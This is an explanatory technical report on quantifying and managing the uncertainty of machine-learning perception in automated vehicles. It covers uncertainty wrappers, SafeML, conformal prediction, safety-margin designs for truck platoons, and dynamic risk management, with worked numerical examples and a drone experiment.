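Groß and colleagues extended the wrapper's tree with four factors that describe the series: the share of images that agree with the vote, the number of images so far, the number of different answers, and the total certainty of the agreeing answers. They compared this wrapper with simpler rules using the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of an error and the outcome, which counts as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. They also measured overconfidence, the part of the score that comes from understating uncertainty.

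| Answer | Uncertainty estimate | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | Ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Majority vote | Ordinary wrapper, latest image only | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Majority vote | Product of all estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Majority vote | Lowest estimate so far | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Majority vote | Highest estimate so far | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
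| Majority vote | Wrapper with series factors | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the estimates gave a respectable Brier score but by far the most overconfidence, which is more dangerous in a car than overstated uncertainty. Taking the highest estimate was safe but overstated the uncertainty most of the time, so a car using it would often slow down unnecessarily. The wrapper with series factors did best on both measures. In 65.9% of cases, it gave an uncertainty of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence. The ordinary wrapper's lowest estimate was more than twice as high and applied to about half as many cases. Two of the new factors alone, the share of agreeing images and the total certainty, produced nearly all of the gain.

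The 99.9% figure calls for some caution because it assumes independent cases. By the formula above, a bound of 0.72% needs a leaf with at least about 950 of them, but the calibration set contained only 392 different signs, each under 28 simulated conditions and in ten images. If each sign counted once, even a leaf with all 392 signs and no errors could support a bound no lower than 1.7%. The simulated conditions add some variety, so the right bound is probably somewhere between the two. Groß and colleagues stress that errors within a series depend strongly on one another. They also kept every image inside the intended scope and left out the scope check, so the result covers only model fit and input quality.

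### Comparison with deep ensembles

In 2021, Lisa Jöckel and Michael Kläs compared wrappers with deep ensembles, including under conditions that are common in practice but far from ideal, such as a shortage of training data. They concluded that wrappers were especially useful under those conditions, according to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022). One possible reason is that a wrapper can use information the network never receives, such as a rain sensor's reading. People can also read a wrapper's decision tree, and its bounds have a statistical basis, which an ensemble's scores lack.

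Both studies that compare wrappers with other methods come from the group that invented wrappers, so an independent comparison would be valuable. Ensemble methods are also still developing. For example, *JUCAL* (2026) proposes a way to calibrate an ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together.

Unlike an ensemble, a wrapper gives the same estimate to every image in a leaf, so it cannot distinguish a clearly visible pedestrian from an oddly posed one if the measured factors are the same. Engineers could use an ensemble's disagreement as one of the factors in the tree. The calibration data would then show how often the network is wrong when the ensemble's members disagree.

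### Can the boundaries be smoother?

A tree's cut-offs are abrupt. If one is at 15 metres, the uncertainty estimate for a pedestrian may jump when the distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, although the detector's task has hardly changed. The jump is unintuitive, and a noisy distance measurement could make the estimate fluctuate, but the abrupt cut-offs do not make the bounds statistically invalid.

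Gerber and colleagues tested five replacements for the tree: a random forest, a single fuzzy tree, a group of fuzzy trees, a single soft tree, and a group of soft trees. A random forest averages many trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. In fuzzy and soft trees, an input near a cut-off goes down more than one branch, and the estimate is a weighted average of the leaves it reaches.

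The data came from a simulated car in town traffic, which recorded images of pedestrians up to 25 metres away, in weather taken from ten years of German observations. The pedestrian detector was a pretrained YOLOv3 model. An output counted as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least 25%, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The training set had about 1.2 million data points, and the calibration and evaluation sets had about 400,000 each. The confidence level was 99.99%.

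| Method | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision tree | 0.122 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.076 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 | 0.086 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.107 |
| Group of soft trees | 0.163 | 0.108 |

All five made the transitions smoother, and the random forest had a slightly better Brier score than the tree. But they were all far more overconfident than the tree, probably because the bound on a leaf depends on a count of errors in that leaf, and an average of several leaves has no such count. The smoother methods are also harder to read and slower to run, since an input to a fuzzy tree with eight levels can reach up to 256 leaves. For a safety function, the tree is the better choice despite its abrupt transitions, because a jump in the estimate does less harm than an estimate that is too low.

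### Comparing recent inputs with the training data

A wrapper must detect when the car has left its operational design domain. A position check can detect that the car has crossed a national border, but not that it has encountered a new type of road sign or unusual fog. SafeML addresses this by measuring how much recent inputs, as a group, differ from the training data.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) describes the method in two phases. During design, engineers summarise each feature of the training data as a cumulative distribution F(x), the share of training images in which the feature is at most x. During operation, the software collects a batch of recent inputs, works out the same curve for them, and measures the distance between the two. One of several possible measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical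 gap between the curves:

D = max |F_training(x) − F_recent(x)|

Suppose 30% of the training images but 80% of the recent ones fall below some brightness. The distance is then at least 0.5. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system can disregard the model's output or call an operator. Individual pixels make poor features, so Farhad and colleagues used the last layer of the traffic-sign network, reduced its 100 outputs to 11 combinations that kept most of the variation, and averaged the distances for those combinations.

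The original method gives only a yes or no, and the result depends heavily on the threshold and batch size. Farhad and colleagues turned the distance into an estimated error rate. They made calibration batches with a growing share of images that the network got wrong, then fitted a curve relating distance to error rate. Any distance larger than those in the calibration batches gives an uncertainty of 1. A graded estimate lets engineers set a stricter limit in some places, such as near schools.

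They tested this on traffic signs with added fog and frost, using batches of 50 images. When the test images had the same corruptions as the calibration images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version rejected 11 batches, all correctly, and missed one batch in which more than half of the answers were wrong. When the corruptions were motion blur and poor focus, it missed none, but five of its 13 rejections were unnecessary. With frost and snow, it missed three bad batches, and seven of its 14 rejections were unnecessary. Under a stricter limit, the new version missed 15 bad batches, while the older fixed thresholds missed around 100. This comparison is rough because the published counts imply different totals of bad batches for the two methods.

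Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) tested the estimate on inputs from entirely different collections. Ten batches of traffic signs scored between 0 and 0.11, while ten batches of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1. For a person detector trained on everyday photographs, batches of similar photographs scored up to 0.15, and street scenes from the Cityscapes collection scored between 0.43 and 0.47. The demonstration did not compare these scores with the detector's errors on the street scenes, so the second result shows that the network processes the street scenes differently, but not that it detects people badly in them.

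SafeML evaluates a batch of images as a whole, so it cannot identify a single bad image. Collecting a batch also takes time. At 30 images a second, a batch of 50 covers 1.7 seconds of video, but a car that passes one sign every ten seconds needs more than eight minutes to collect images of 50 different signs.

More fundamentally, nobody can state how reliably a method of this kind detects out-of-scope inputs. Engineers can measure its false-alarm rate on data from inside the operational design domain, but they have no representative sample of everything outside it. Kläs and colleagues therefore recommend such detectors as a last line of defence but would not count them in a numerical safety argument. The reliability of a position check can be estimated, because fleet data can show how often cars cross the border and how often the check would detect this.

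### Conformal prediction

A supervisor can sometimes act on a set of possible answers instead of a single one. If it knows that an object is either a pedestrian or a cyclist, it can brake in either case. Conformal prediction supplies such a set, and the designer chooses how often the set may leave out the right answer. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) explains that an uncertainty measure built with deep learning is not guaranteed to match the model's real errors, and that conformal prediction aims to provide such a guarantee.

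In the simplest version, engineers take n labelled images that the network did not see in training. They give each image a score for how badly the network did, such as 1 minus the softmax score of the true class. They sort these scores from lowest to highest and find the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of sets that may leave out the right answer. This score is the cut-off q. For a new image X, the set C(X) contains every class whose score is no higher than q. If Y is the true class, the coverage guarantee is

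P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 calibration images and α = 5%, the cut-off is the 950th score. Suppose it is 0.80. The set then includes every class with a softmax score of at least 0.20. If the network's softmax scores for a figure at the roadside are 0.67 for pedestrian, 0.24 for cyclist and 0.09 for signpost, the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}.

The guarantee holds even if the network is poor or its softmax scores are miscalibrated, though a poor network produces larger sets. But it requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. If the calibration images come from summer and the new one from a snowstorm, they are not exchangeable and the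 guarantee no longer applies.

The 95% is also an average over all images. A detector used in daylight 90% of the time could have coverage of 99% by day and only 59% at night, and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee also does not apply separately to sets with one member. If the set contains only "no pedestrian", a supervisor cannot conclude that this answer has a 95% chance of being right, because the errors may be concentrated in single-member sets. A wrapper estimates that chance more directly, since its estimate refers to a single answer in a stated group of situations.

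*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods and an estimate from inside the model. The wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainty for single answers, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. For sets of possible answers, combining the two methods worked best. The resulting sets adapted better to the difficulty of the input and had more even coverage across situations.

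Conformal prediction also needs a lot of data when α is small. For α to be one in a million, n has to be at least 999,999. With fewer images, the required position is beyond the end of the list, and only a set that contains every class meets the guarantee. The method is more practical with a larger α, for example in robots that ask a person for help when the set contains more than one possible action.

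### Guarantees under distribution shift

A wrapper's bounds can stay valid under a common kind of shift in which familiar situations become more or less frequent. Suppose a detector is wrong 0.5% of the time in dry weather and 5% in rain. If the share of rainy driving rises from 10% to 50%, the overall error rate rises from about 1% to almost 3%, but the estimate for each situation is still right. Conformal prediction with a single cut-off lacks this protection because its guarantee depends on the mix of situations in the calibration data. Calibrating a separate cut-off for each situation can provide some protection, but each cut-off then needs its own calibration data.

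Neither guarantee holds if the error rate changes within a situation. If snow is not among the wrapper's factors, the wrapper may assign a snowy road to the leaf for dry weather and give it a bound that doesn't apply. A broken rain sensor has the same effect. The bound will look as precise as before, but its confidence level will no longer be valid.

The formula p (1 − s) + s remains valid even then, as long as s covers the chance of meeting such conditions, because it counts them all as failures. But no calibration set can confirm s for conditions that nobody has thought of. SafeML may raise an alarm once enough strange inputs have arrived, and the supervisor can then treat s as 1 and stop using the output, but no guarantee covers the inputs that arrive before the alarm.

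## What should a supervisor do when uncertainty rises?

When a supervisor rejects an output, the vehicle still needs a value to act on. For example, a truck's safe following distance depends on how slippery the road is, so the truck needs a value for slipperiness even when the supervisor rejects the estimate. The supervisor can substitute a worst-case value, which is safe but usually reduces performance, or keep the estimate and add a margin that grows with the uncertainty.

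In their 2022 paper on architectural patterns, Groß and colleagues describe four designs for responding to rising uncertainty. In each, a small piece of conventional software sits between the AI component and the software that uses its output. This intermediate software tracks the uncertainty about one failure mode, or way the output can be wrong, such as being too low. Errors in the other direction may only waste time or road space.

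### Four designs from two choices

The AI component can supply either one value with its uncertainty or a whole distribution, which gives an uncertainty for every possible value. The acceptable uncertainty can be fixed or can depend on the situation. Together, these choices produce four designs:

| | Fixed acceptable uncertainty | Situation-dependent acceptable uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **One value with its uncertainty** | Uncertainty supervisor | Adaptive uncertainty supervisor |
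| **Distribution** | Safety margin selector | Adaptive safety margin selector |

An uncertainty supervisor replaces an estimated value with the worst case when its uncertainty is unacceptable. A safety margin selector picks the least pessimistic value whose uncertainty is still acceptable, so it rarely has to discard an estimate completely. The adaptive designs use an extra input, such as the vehicle's speed, to set the acceptable uncertainty.

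The adaptive designs are the simplest examples of adjusting a requirement at run time. A fixed design must always meet the same requirement, such as at most a one-in-a-million chance that the value is too low. In an adaptive design, that limit changes as the vehicle drives, following a rule that engineers wrote before release.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) treats the designs as variations on "value overriding", in which software replaces doubtful data with safe values. This works only if a safe value exists, and for a doubtful obstacle there may be none. *Introducing ASIL inspired dynamic tactical safety decision framework for automated vehicles* (Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues, 2017) works through a case in which a car's radar mistakes water spray for a vehicle and the car brakes hard, with another car only 20 metres behind. Treating every doubtful echo as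 an obstacle would cause this hazard.

Other methods extend the margin selector's logic from a single number to a whole scene. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes PURSS, in which the perception software passes on a set of possible scenes that contains the true one with a stated confidence. The car may then take only actions that are safe in every scene in the set. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a controller that acts on the riskiest state compatible with the perception output. The paper proves that the system stays safe as long as perception errors stay within specified limits, but developers still need evidence that a neural network's errors stay within them.

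A hard cut-off can also make a vehicle behave erratically, because an uncertainty supervisor switches back and forth between the estimate and the worst case when the uncertainty stays close to the threshold. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026), a paper on planning from camera images, notes that a fixed cut-off is sensitive to the choice of threshold. Its alternative gradually replaces the network's probabilities with equal ones as uncertainty rises. This avoids the sudden switch, but equal probabilities are not a worst case, so a safety function would need something more pessimistic.

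### Two trucks on a motorway

Groß and colleagues tested their designs on trucks in a platoon, a convoy in which software controls the gaps. The software must account for how hard the leading truck can brake, which depends on the grip between its tyres and the road, expressed as a friction coefficient, μ. A leader with more grip can stop sooner, so the dangerous error is to underestimate μ. The worst case is therefore an exceptionally good road surface, for which Groß and colleagues assumed a μ of 1.1.

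They took the safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For two trucks at the same speed v, the follower needs a distance of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − v² / 2gμ

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the follower's reaction time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the braking it can guarantee afterwards, and g is 9.81 m/s². The first three terms are the follower's stopping distance and the last is the leader's. If the leader brakes first and harder, the gap shrinks until both trucks have stopped, so comparing their stopping distances is enough.

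The study was a simulation with assumed distributions and used no real truck or friction estimator. Speeds ranged from 60 to 80 km/h. The average grip was 0.8 on dry asphalt, 0.64 on wet asphalt, 0.41 on snow and 0.14 on ice or standing water. Groß and colleagues assumed that estimation errors were normally distributed, with a standard deviation ranging from 0.02 on the best roads to 0.075 on ice. The acceptable uncertainty was one in a million. In the adaptive designs, it rose to one in 100,000 while a driver was supervising, and they assumed a driver supervised half the time.

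| How the follower sets the leader's grip | Average grip assumed | Distance, 0.1 s reaction | Distance, 0.8 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.10 | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| Estimate with one static uncertainty | 1.06 | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| One value, fixed threshold | 1.01 | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| One value, varying threshold | 1.00 | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Distribution, fixed threshold | 0.92 | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
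| Distribution, varying threshold | 0.91 | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best design saves 4.3 metres at either reaction time, because the reaction time affects only the follower's stopping distance. This saving is 29% of the distance at a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and 13% at 0.8 seconds. Using a distribution instead of one value accounts for about 2 metres of the saving. Adding the varying threshold to the distribution design saves only another 0.27 metres.

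The single-value designs do worse because they add the same margin to the estimate in all weather. On the best dry road, a margin of 0.10 is five standard deviations, so the estimate would be too low about 0.3 times in a million. In rain, where the standard deviation is 0.04, the same margin would leave a 0.6% chance of error, so the supervisor would fall back on 1.1. A margin selector would widen the margin to 0.19 and still use the estimate.

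Groß and colleagues suggest that a 13% shorter distance between trucks could raise road capacity by about as much, but this leaves out the length of the trucks. With trucks 16.5 metres long, the gain would be about 9%. The four assumed weather conditions also add up to 465 days a year, so they make sense only as relative weights.

A more serious problem is that 1.1 may be too high a worst case for a truck. The leader's brakes limit its braking as well as its tyres, and Groß and colleagues include both limits in their equations. If the follower knew that the leader's brakes could not exceed 8 m/s², for example, it could safely assume an effective grip of 0.82. The AI estimate with its margin would then bring no benefit on a dry road.

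### One case in numbers

Suppose that the estimated grip is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.02 and both trucks are travelling at 70 km/h. A normally distributed error exceeds 4.75 standard deviations once in a million cases, so the margin selector uses a grip of

0.8 + 4.75 × 0.02 ≈ 0.895

At this speed, the leader stops in 19.3/μ metres, where μ is the grip. That is 21.5 metres with a grip of 0.895 and 17.5 metres in the worst case, so the follower can drive about 4 metres closer. If the follower brakes at about 6.4 m/s², as the distances in the table imply, and reacts in 0.1 seconds, it needs a gap of about 10.6 metres instead of 14.6.

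Relaxing the acceptable uncertainty to one in 100,000 lowers the margin to 4.26 standard deviations and the assumed grip to 0.885. The follower gains only another 0.24 metres for a tenfold higher chance of error, because a small change in the margin has a large effect on the probability this far from the mean of a normal distribution.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. Groß and colleagues justify it with the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent influences tends towards a normal distribution. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the same argument for perception errors. But the theorem describes the middle of a distribution much better than its tails. If the errors followed a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation but heavier tails, the selector would need to use a grip of 0.986. The saving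 over the worst case would fall from 4 metres to 2, and relaxing the threshold would save 0.67 metres instead of 0.24. Errors beyond the original margin of 0.095 would occur about 600 times in a million instead of once. A few thousand independent test cases would therefore usually be enough to tell the two distributions apart, but confirming the rate of one in a million by counting errors would still take millions of cases.

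A threshold on probability also doesn't account for how bad an error would be. If the follower assumed a grip of 0.895, it would hit the leader in an emergency stop at about 14 km/h if the true grip was 0.95, and at about 26 km/h if it was 1.1. Risk depends on both the frequency and the severity of errors, so an engineer would need to know both to choose the acceptable uncertainty well.

### When a varying threshold pays off

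A varying threshold makes more difference when the AI component is less accurate, up to a point. With a standard deviation of 0.05 in the same example, the strict threshold saves 1.05 metres compared with the worst case and the relaxed one saves 1.50. Neither saves anything when the component is even less accurate, and Groß and colleagues found no benefit at a grip of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A varying threshold is therefore useful mainly at moderate accuracy, where the estimate is usable but the choice of threshold still matters.

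A developer may gain more by improving the estimate than by relaxing the threshold. In the example, reducing the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.02 would save a further 3 metres at the strict threshold, while relaxing the threshold would save 0.45 metres.

The system must also identify correctly which situation it is in. Suppose a camera monitoring the driver reports an inattentive driver as attentive 10% of the time. During inattentive driving, the threshold will then be one in 100,000 for 10% of the time and one in a million for the rest. The average is 1.9 in a million, almost twice the intended limit.

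Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, studied a related problem with a detector of people in street images. They estimated that the detector finds 25% of people in fog at dawn or dusk, based on only 22 people in the test set, and 65% on clear days, based on 4,242 people. When they moved some of the clear-day results into the foggy category, the estimate for fog rose noticeably. By their formula, mislabelling just 1% of the clear-day results as foggy would double it to about 50%. A supervisor that used this inflated estimate would rely on the detector too much in fog.

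The same design choice appears in AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) keeps its confidence threshold fixed throughout each task, although more uncertainty is acceptable in a search than in a final answer. It leaves to future work stricter limits for high-stakes steps, such as spending money.

### Earlier requirements that could relax

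In *RELAX* (2009), Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues proposed a language for writing requirements that a system may relax while it runs. One of their examples is an office system that has to synchronise a worker's devices every 30 minutes. If the network may fail, the engineer can relax this to "as close as possible to" every 30 minutes. The engineer also lists what the system must monitor to know its surroundings, and marks the requirements that the system must never relax.

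*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) objects that nobody can tell whether a system has met such a requirement. "As early as possible", for example, technically permits any later time. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps and their Role in the Requirements Engineering* (2011) distinguishes this fuzzy kind of relaxation from a probabilistic kind, which limits how often a system may miss a requirement. Groß and colleagues' adaptive designs are closer to the probabilistic kind. They set a number for each situation, so engineers can in principle test whether the system meets it.

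Khastgir and colleagues proposed rating risk continuously during a journey, using the integrity levels of ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers normally assign a level during design, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. Under the proposal, the car would calculate all three factors from its current speed, distances and surroundings.

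In Khastgir and colleagues' water-spray example, the car is travelling at 72 km/h with another car 40 metres ahead. Unintended braking could cause a rear-end collision, which they rate at level D. They calculate that speeding up lowers the rating to B, because the car moves away from the car behind. But it also gets closer to the car ahead, and at some point a frontal collision becomes the greater danger. They acknowledge this conflict and note that the system that detects the hazard would itself have to meet level D, so lowering the rating on the road would not make the whole system cheaper to develop.

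In the truck example, the requirement changes to suit the situation, while Khastgir's car changes its behaviour to lower its risk. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* also adjusts behaviour, by limiting a vehicle's driving decisions according to its capabilities and the external conditions so that it meets a fixed risk criterion. Adjusting behaviour is easier to defend in a safety case than changing the requirement, because the level of risk that society has to accept stays the same.

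### Does a supervising driver justify a looser threshold?

In the truck simulation, the threshold is ten times looser when a driver is supervising. This keeps the risk constant only if the driver prevents nine in ten of the collisions that underestimating the leader's grip would cause.

That is hard to believe at a distance of 10 metres. If the leader brakes hard, the follower's software brakes after 0.1 seconds. A driver who reacts after 0.8 seconds can add nothing, because the truck is already braking as hard as it can. If the driver had to brake without the software, the truck would need a distance of 29 metres, according to the simulation's results for that reaction time. The driver could prevent the collision only by noticing beforehand that the gap was too short, and nobody can see that the leader's grip is 0.95 instead of 0.89.

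A driver may still be able to deal with other failures, such as a radar that loses track of the leader long before the leader brakes, but only with enough warning. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) note in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that many experts doubt whether today's perception systems can look far enough ahead to give a driver time to take over. People also find it hard to stay attentive while supervising automation.

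Speed, which Groß and colleagues mention as an example, is a better reason to vary the threshold. A truck can measure its own speed reliably, and at 35 km/h the highest impact speed in the worked case would fall from about 26 km/h to 13. Engineers could then set a looser threshold for low speeds. But they cannot keep dividing driving into finer situations to justify looser requirements, because ISO 26262 restricts this.

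### Errors that last

A threshold of one in a million applies to each estimate, whereas a safety target usually applies to an hour of driving. Converting one to the other requires knowing how successive estimates depend on each other, which Groß and colleagues list as an open issue.

Suppose the truck estimates the leader's grip ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous underestimate in an hour is 3.5%, but each one lasts only a tenth of a second, too short for the gap to change much. If a single cause, such as an unfamiliar road surface, makes all the estimates in an hour right or wrong together, the chance of an underestimate falls to one in a million per hour. But if that happened, the truck would follow too closely for the whole hour, and any emergency stop in that time could end in a collision. The share of wrong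 estimates is the same in both cases, so the threshold alone doesn't determine the risk.

Dependence causes a larger error if the software averages estimates to make them more precise. With 100 independent estimates, the standard deviation of the average would fall from 0.02 to 0.002, and the margin selector could use a grip of 0.81. If half of the variance came from a cause that all 100 estimates shared, the standard deviation would fall only to 0.014, and the correct value would be 0.87. A follower that wrongly assumed independence would drive about 1.6 metres too close. Groß and colleagues later studied traffic-sign errors that were strongly dependent in this way.

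### Errors that coincide

Engineers often combine sensors, hoping they won't fail together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, for example, rely on at least two independent systems to detect each object. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide data to check this assumption. They ran one detector on camera images and another on LiDAR (laser scanner) measurements, and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each found.

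Within 10 metres of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and the LiDAR detector missed 15.6%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same object in about 2.9% of cases, but they did so in 5.2%, almost twice as often. Beyond 50 metres, both missed 58% of objects, compared with the 48% expected if their errors were independent. These figures count each object in a single frame and depend on the two detectors chosen, so they do not show how often a car would overlook an object completely. They do show that multiplying the two error rates is not a valid way to estimate how often both detectors miss the same object.

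The sensors may also share a fault unrelated to visibility. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to software faults that freeze or delay data before the system combines it. Calibration faults can misalign the sensors' measurements while each sensor still appears healthy. An uncertainty estimate based on image quality would not reveal either kind of fault.

Ignoring dependence can make a system too cautious rather than overconfident. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) tested a method that produces a set of possible states of the world and wrongly treats perception errors as independent. When errors were strongly correlated, the main effect was that the set was up to 4.6 times as large as necessary. The probability the method assigned to the set stayed within 4.4 percentage points of the true one, but a discrepancy of even a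 few percentage points would be far too large for a threshold of one in a million.

### Sharing an uncertainty budget

A safe distance depends on several uncertain values, such as the leader's grip, the follower's grip and the two speeds. Groß and colleagues suggest "budgeting", which means giving each value a share of the total acceptable uncertainty. If the total is one in a million and there are two uncertain values, each might get 0.5 in a million.

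Budgets of this kind don't require independent errors, because the union bound guarantees that the chance of at least one value being wrong never exceeds the sum of the separate chances. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) applies the same rule to robots. It sets aside part of the total risk for the worst environments, where the perception model may fail to detect hazards, and uses the rest for all other environments.

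For a margin selector, sharing the budget adds little to the required distance if the estimates are accurate. In the worked case, halving the budget for the leader's grip raises the assumed value from 0.895 to 0.898 and lengthens the required distance by about 7 centimetres. With a tenth of the budget, the increase is about 21 centimetres. The increase can be much larger in a single-value design. An estimate with an uncertainty of 0.7 in a million passes with the full budget but fails with half of it, and the truck then has to drop back by about 4 metres.

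Fixed shares also waste part of the budget. The supervisor may reject a grip estimate whose uncertainty slightly exceeds its share, even when the speed measurement uses almost none of its own. Groß and colleagues therefore suggest combining all the uncertainties in the distance calculation and applying a single threshold to the resulting distance.

This could save a lot of space in a platoon, because both trucks drive on the same road. If each truck's grip is estimated at 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.02, separate budgets require the follower to assume that the leader's grip is 0.90 and its own is only 0.70, so it needs a distance of about 8.5 metres. If both trucks always had the same grip, and nothing else limited their braking, about 2.5 metres would be enough whatever the grip was. Real trucks differ in their tyres, loads and brakes, so the right distance lies in between. To find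 it, engineers would have to measure how closely the two trucks' grip varies together, including in the rare conditions that matter most.

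## What is dynamic dependability management, and how do its frameworks work?

Dynamic dependability management aims to keep a system acceptably dependable while it runs. Software monitors uncertainty and risk across the whole system and adjusts the system's behaviour or its requirements in response. The truck in a platoon adjusts one threshold for one estimate, but a complete vehicle has several AI components, and whether a doubtful output from one of them is dangerous depends on the others and on what is happening around the vehicle. A blurred camera image, for example, matters much more beside a school than in an empty car park.

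### From the worst case to the current risk

*Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management* (Trapp, Weiß and Schneider, 2018) introduced the idea under the name dynamic safety management. Its framework combines monitoring with safety models that the system evaluates during operation. The system uses the results to adapt itself in ways that improve its performance without making it unsafe. The paper illustrates this with a single car.

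Cost was part of the motive for managing safety at run time. Engineers who fix every safety measure before release must assume the worst about each situation the vehicle might meet. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, Weiss and Trapp (2019) argued that such strict assumptions would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at a reasonable cost. They wanted the system to respond to the risk in its actual surroundings instead.

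In *Managing Uncertainty of AI-based Perception for Autonomous Systems* (2019), Henne, Schwaiger and Weiss identified methods for quantifying the uncertainty of AI-based perception. They then outlined how the uncertainty estimates, together with dynamic safety management, could make perception dependable enough for life-critical systems.

One way to use the information is to merge two views of the road. An AI component supplies a detailed view, and a simpler path that engineers can verify, such as a radar that reports only the distance to the nearest object, supplies a coarse one. If the AI component classifies an object ahead as a plastic bag with low uncertainty, the car can drive on. If the uncertainty is high, the car treats the object as an obstacle because the radar has detected something there. Schneider and colleagues describe a similar arrangement of parallel channels, in which the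 simplest channel is responsible for safety. Ideally, the more complex channels work so well that the car never needs the simplest one.

Schneider and colleagues call their version dynamic risk management and divide it into a repeating cycle of monitoring, analysis, planning and action. The analysis consists of a risk assessment, which covers what could go wrong in the current surroundings, such as a child running into the road, and a capability assessment, which covers what the vehicle can currently do, such as how far it can see and how quickly it can stop. The planning step then adjusts settings that engineers would otherwise fix during development. For example, it could change the parameters of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the driving rules behind the truck distances. Human drivers often break those rules in ordinary traffic, so a car that always follows them with fixed parameters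 may drive too cautiously.

Uncertain perception is part of both the capability assessment and the risk assessment, and Schneider and colleagues warn that engineers have to divide it carefully between the two. Suppose fog makes a pedestrian detector unreliable. The capability assessment could shorten the distance at which the car is assumed to detect people reliably, and the risk assessment could raise the estimated probability that somebody is standing in the fog. The car slows down twice for the same reason if both assessments make their adjustment, or not at all if the engineers of each leave the fog to the other.

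Some versions of dynamic dependability management don't require a live estimate of risk. According to Fraunhofer's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4*, a self-adapting system must at least have information about which components it can use, under which conditions and in which configuration. Engineers can analyse the risk of each configuration before release, so the system only has to choose among them. This is much easier to check than software that calculates the risk itself, but the system can respond only to conditions that the engineers prepared a configuration for.

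### Passing uncertainty from one component to the next

In *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components*, Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier frameworks used uncertainty only from perception. In many autonomous systems, the component that turns perception into movement is also a neural network. If it receives only perception's best guess, it treats confident and uncertain guesses alike, and its own uncertainty estimate doesn't account for the uncertainty in perception.

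They studied this with a simulated drone that flies through a series of gates. A perception network compresses each small camera image into ten numbers, and a control network converts those into four commands, three for the drone's speed in each direction and one for how fast it turns. To pass the perception network's uncertainty on to the control stage, they ran the perception network 32 times per image with Monte Carlo dropout, which produced 32 slightly different sets of ten numbers. They fed each set to an ensemble of five control networks, which gave 160 predictions, each with a value μ and a variance σ² for every command.

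The mean of the values becomes the command, and the total variance is

average of σ² + average of (μ − mean)²

The first term is the error the control networks expect even when they have a definite input. The second is the disagreement among the 160 predictions, whether it comes from perception or control.

Suppose the drone can see two gates, one on each side. Half of the predicted velocities are 1 metre per second to the left and half are 1 metre per second to the right, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The total variance is 0.04 + 1 = 1.04, so the standard deviation is about 1.02. A single control network that received one set of numbers might have output 0.2, about a fifth of that.

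A weakness of using the mean is that it can be a command none of the predictions recommended. In this example, the mean of the 160 predictions is zero, so the drone flies straight ahead between the gates. Arnez and colleagues found predictions with two peaks like these for an image with two gates. They suggest choosing one of the peaks instead of the mean, but in their flights the drone used the mean.

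### The drone experiment

The course was a circle of eight gates with a radius of 8 metres. Arnez and colleagues displaced the gates at random at two noise levels. They moved gates by up to 1 metre inwards or outwards and 2 metres vertically at the lower level, and by up to 1.5 metres inwards or outwards and 3 metres vertically at the higher level. Each model flew three times on each of six tracks per level, so every gate count below is an average over 18 flights. A count above eight means the drone completed more than one lap.

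| Perception network | Samples per image | Control | Calibration error | Gates, lower noise | Gates, higher noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 32 | Five networks with predicted variance | 0.0070 | 19.77 | 9.22 |
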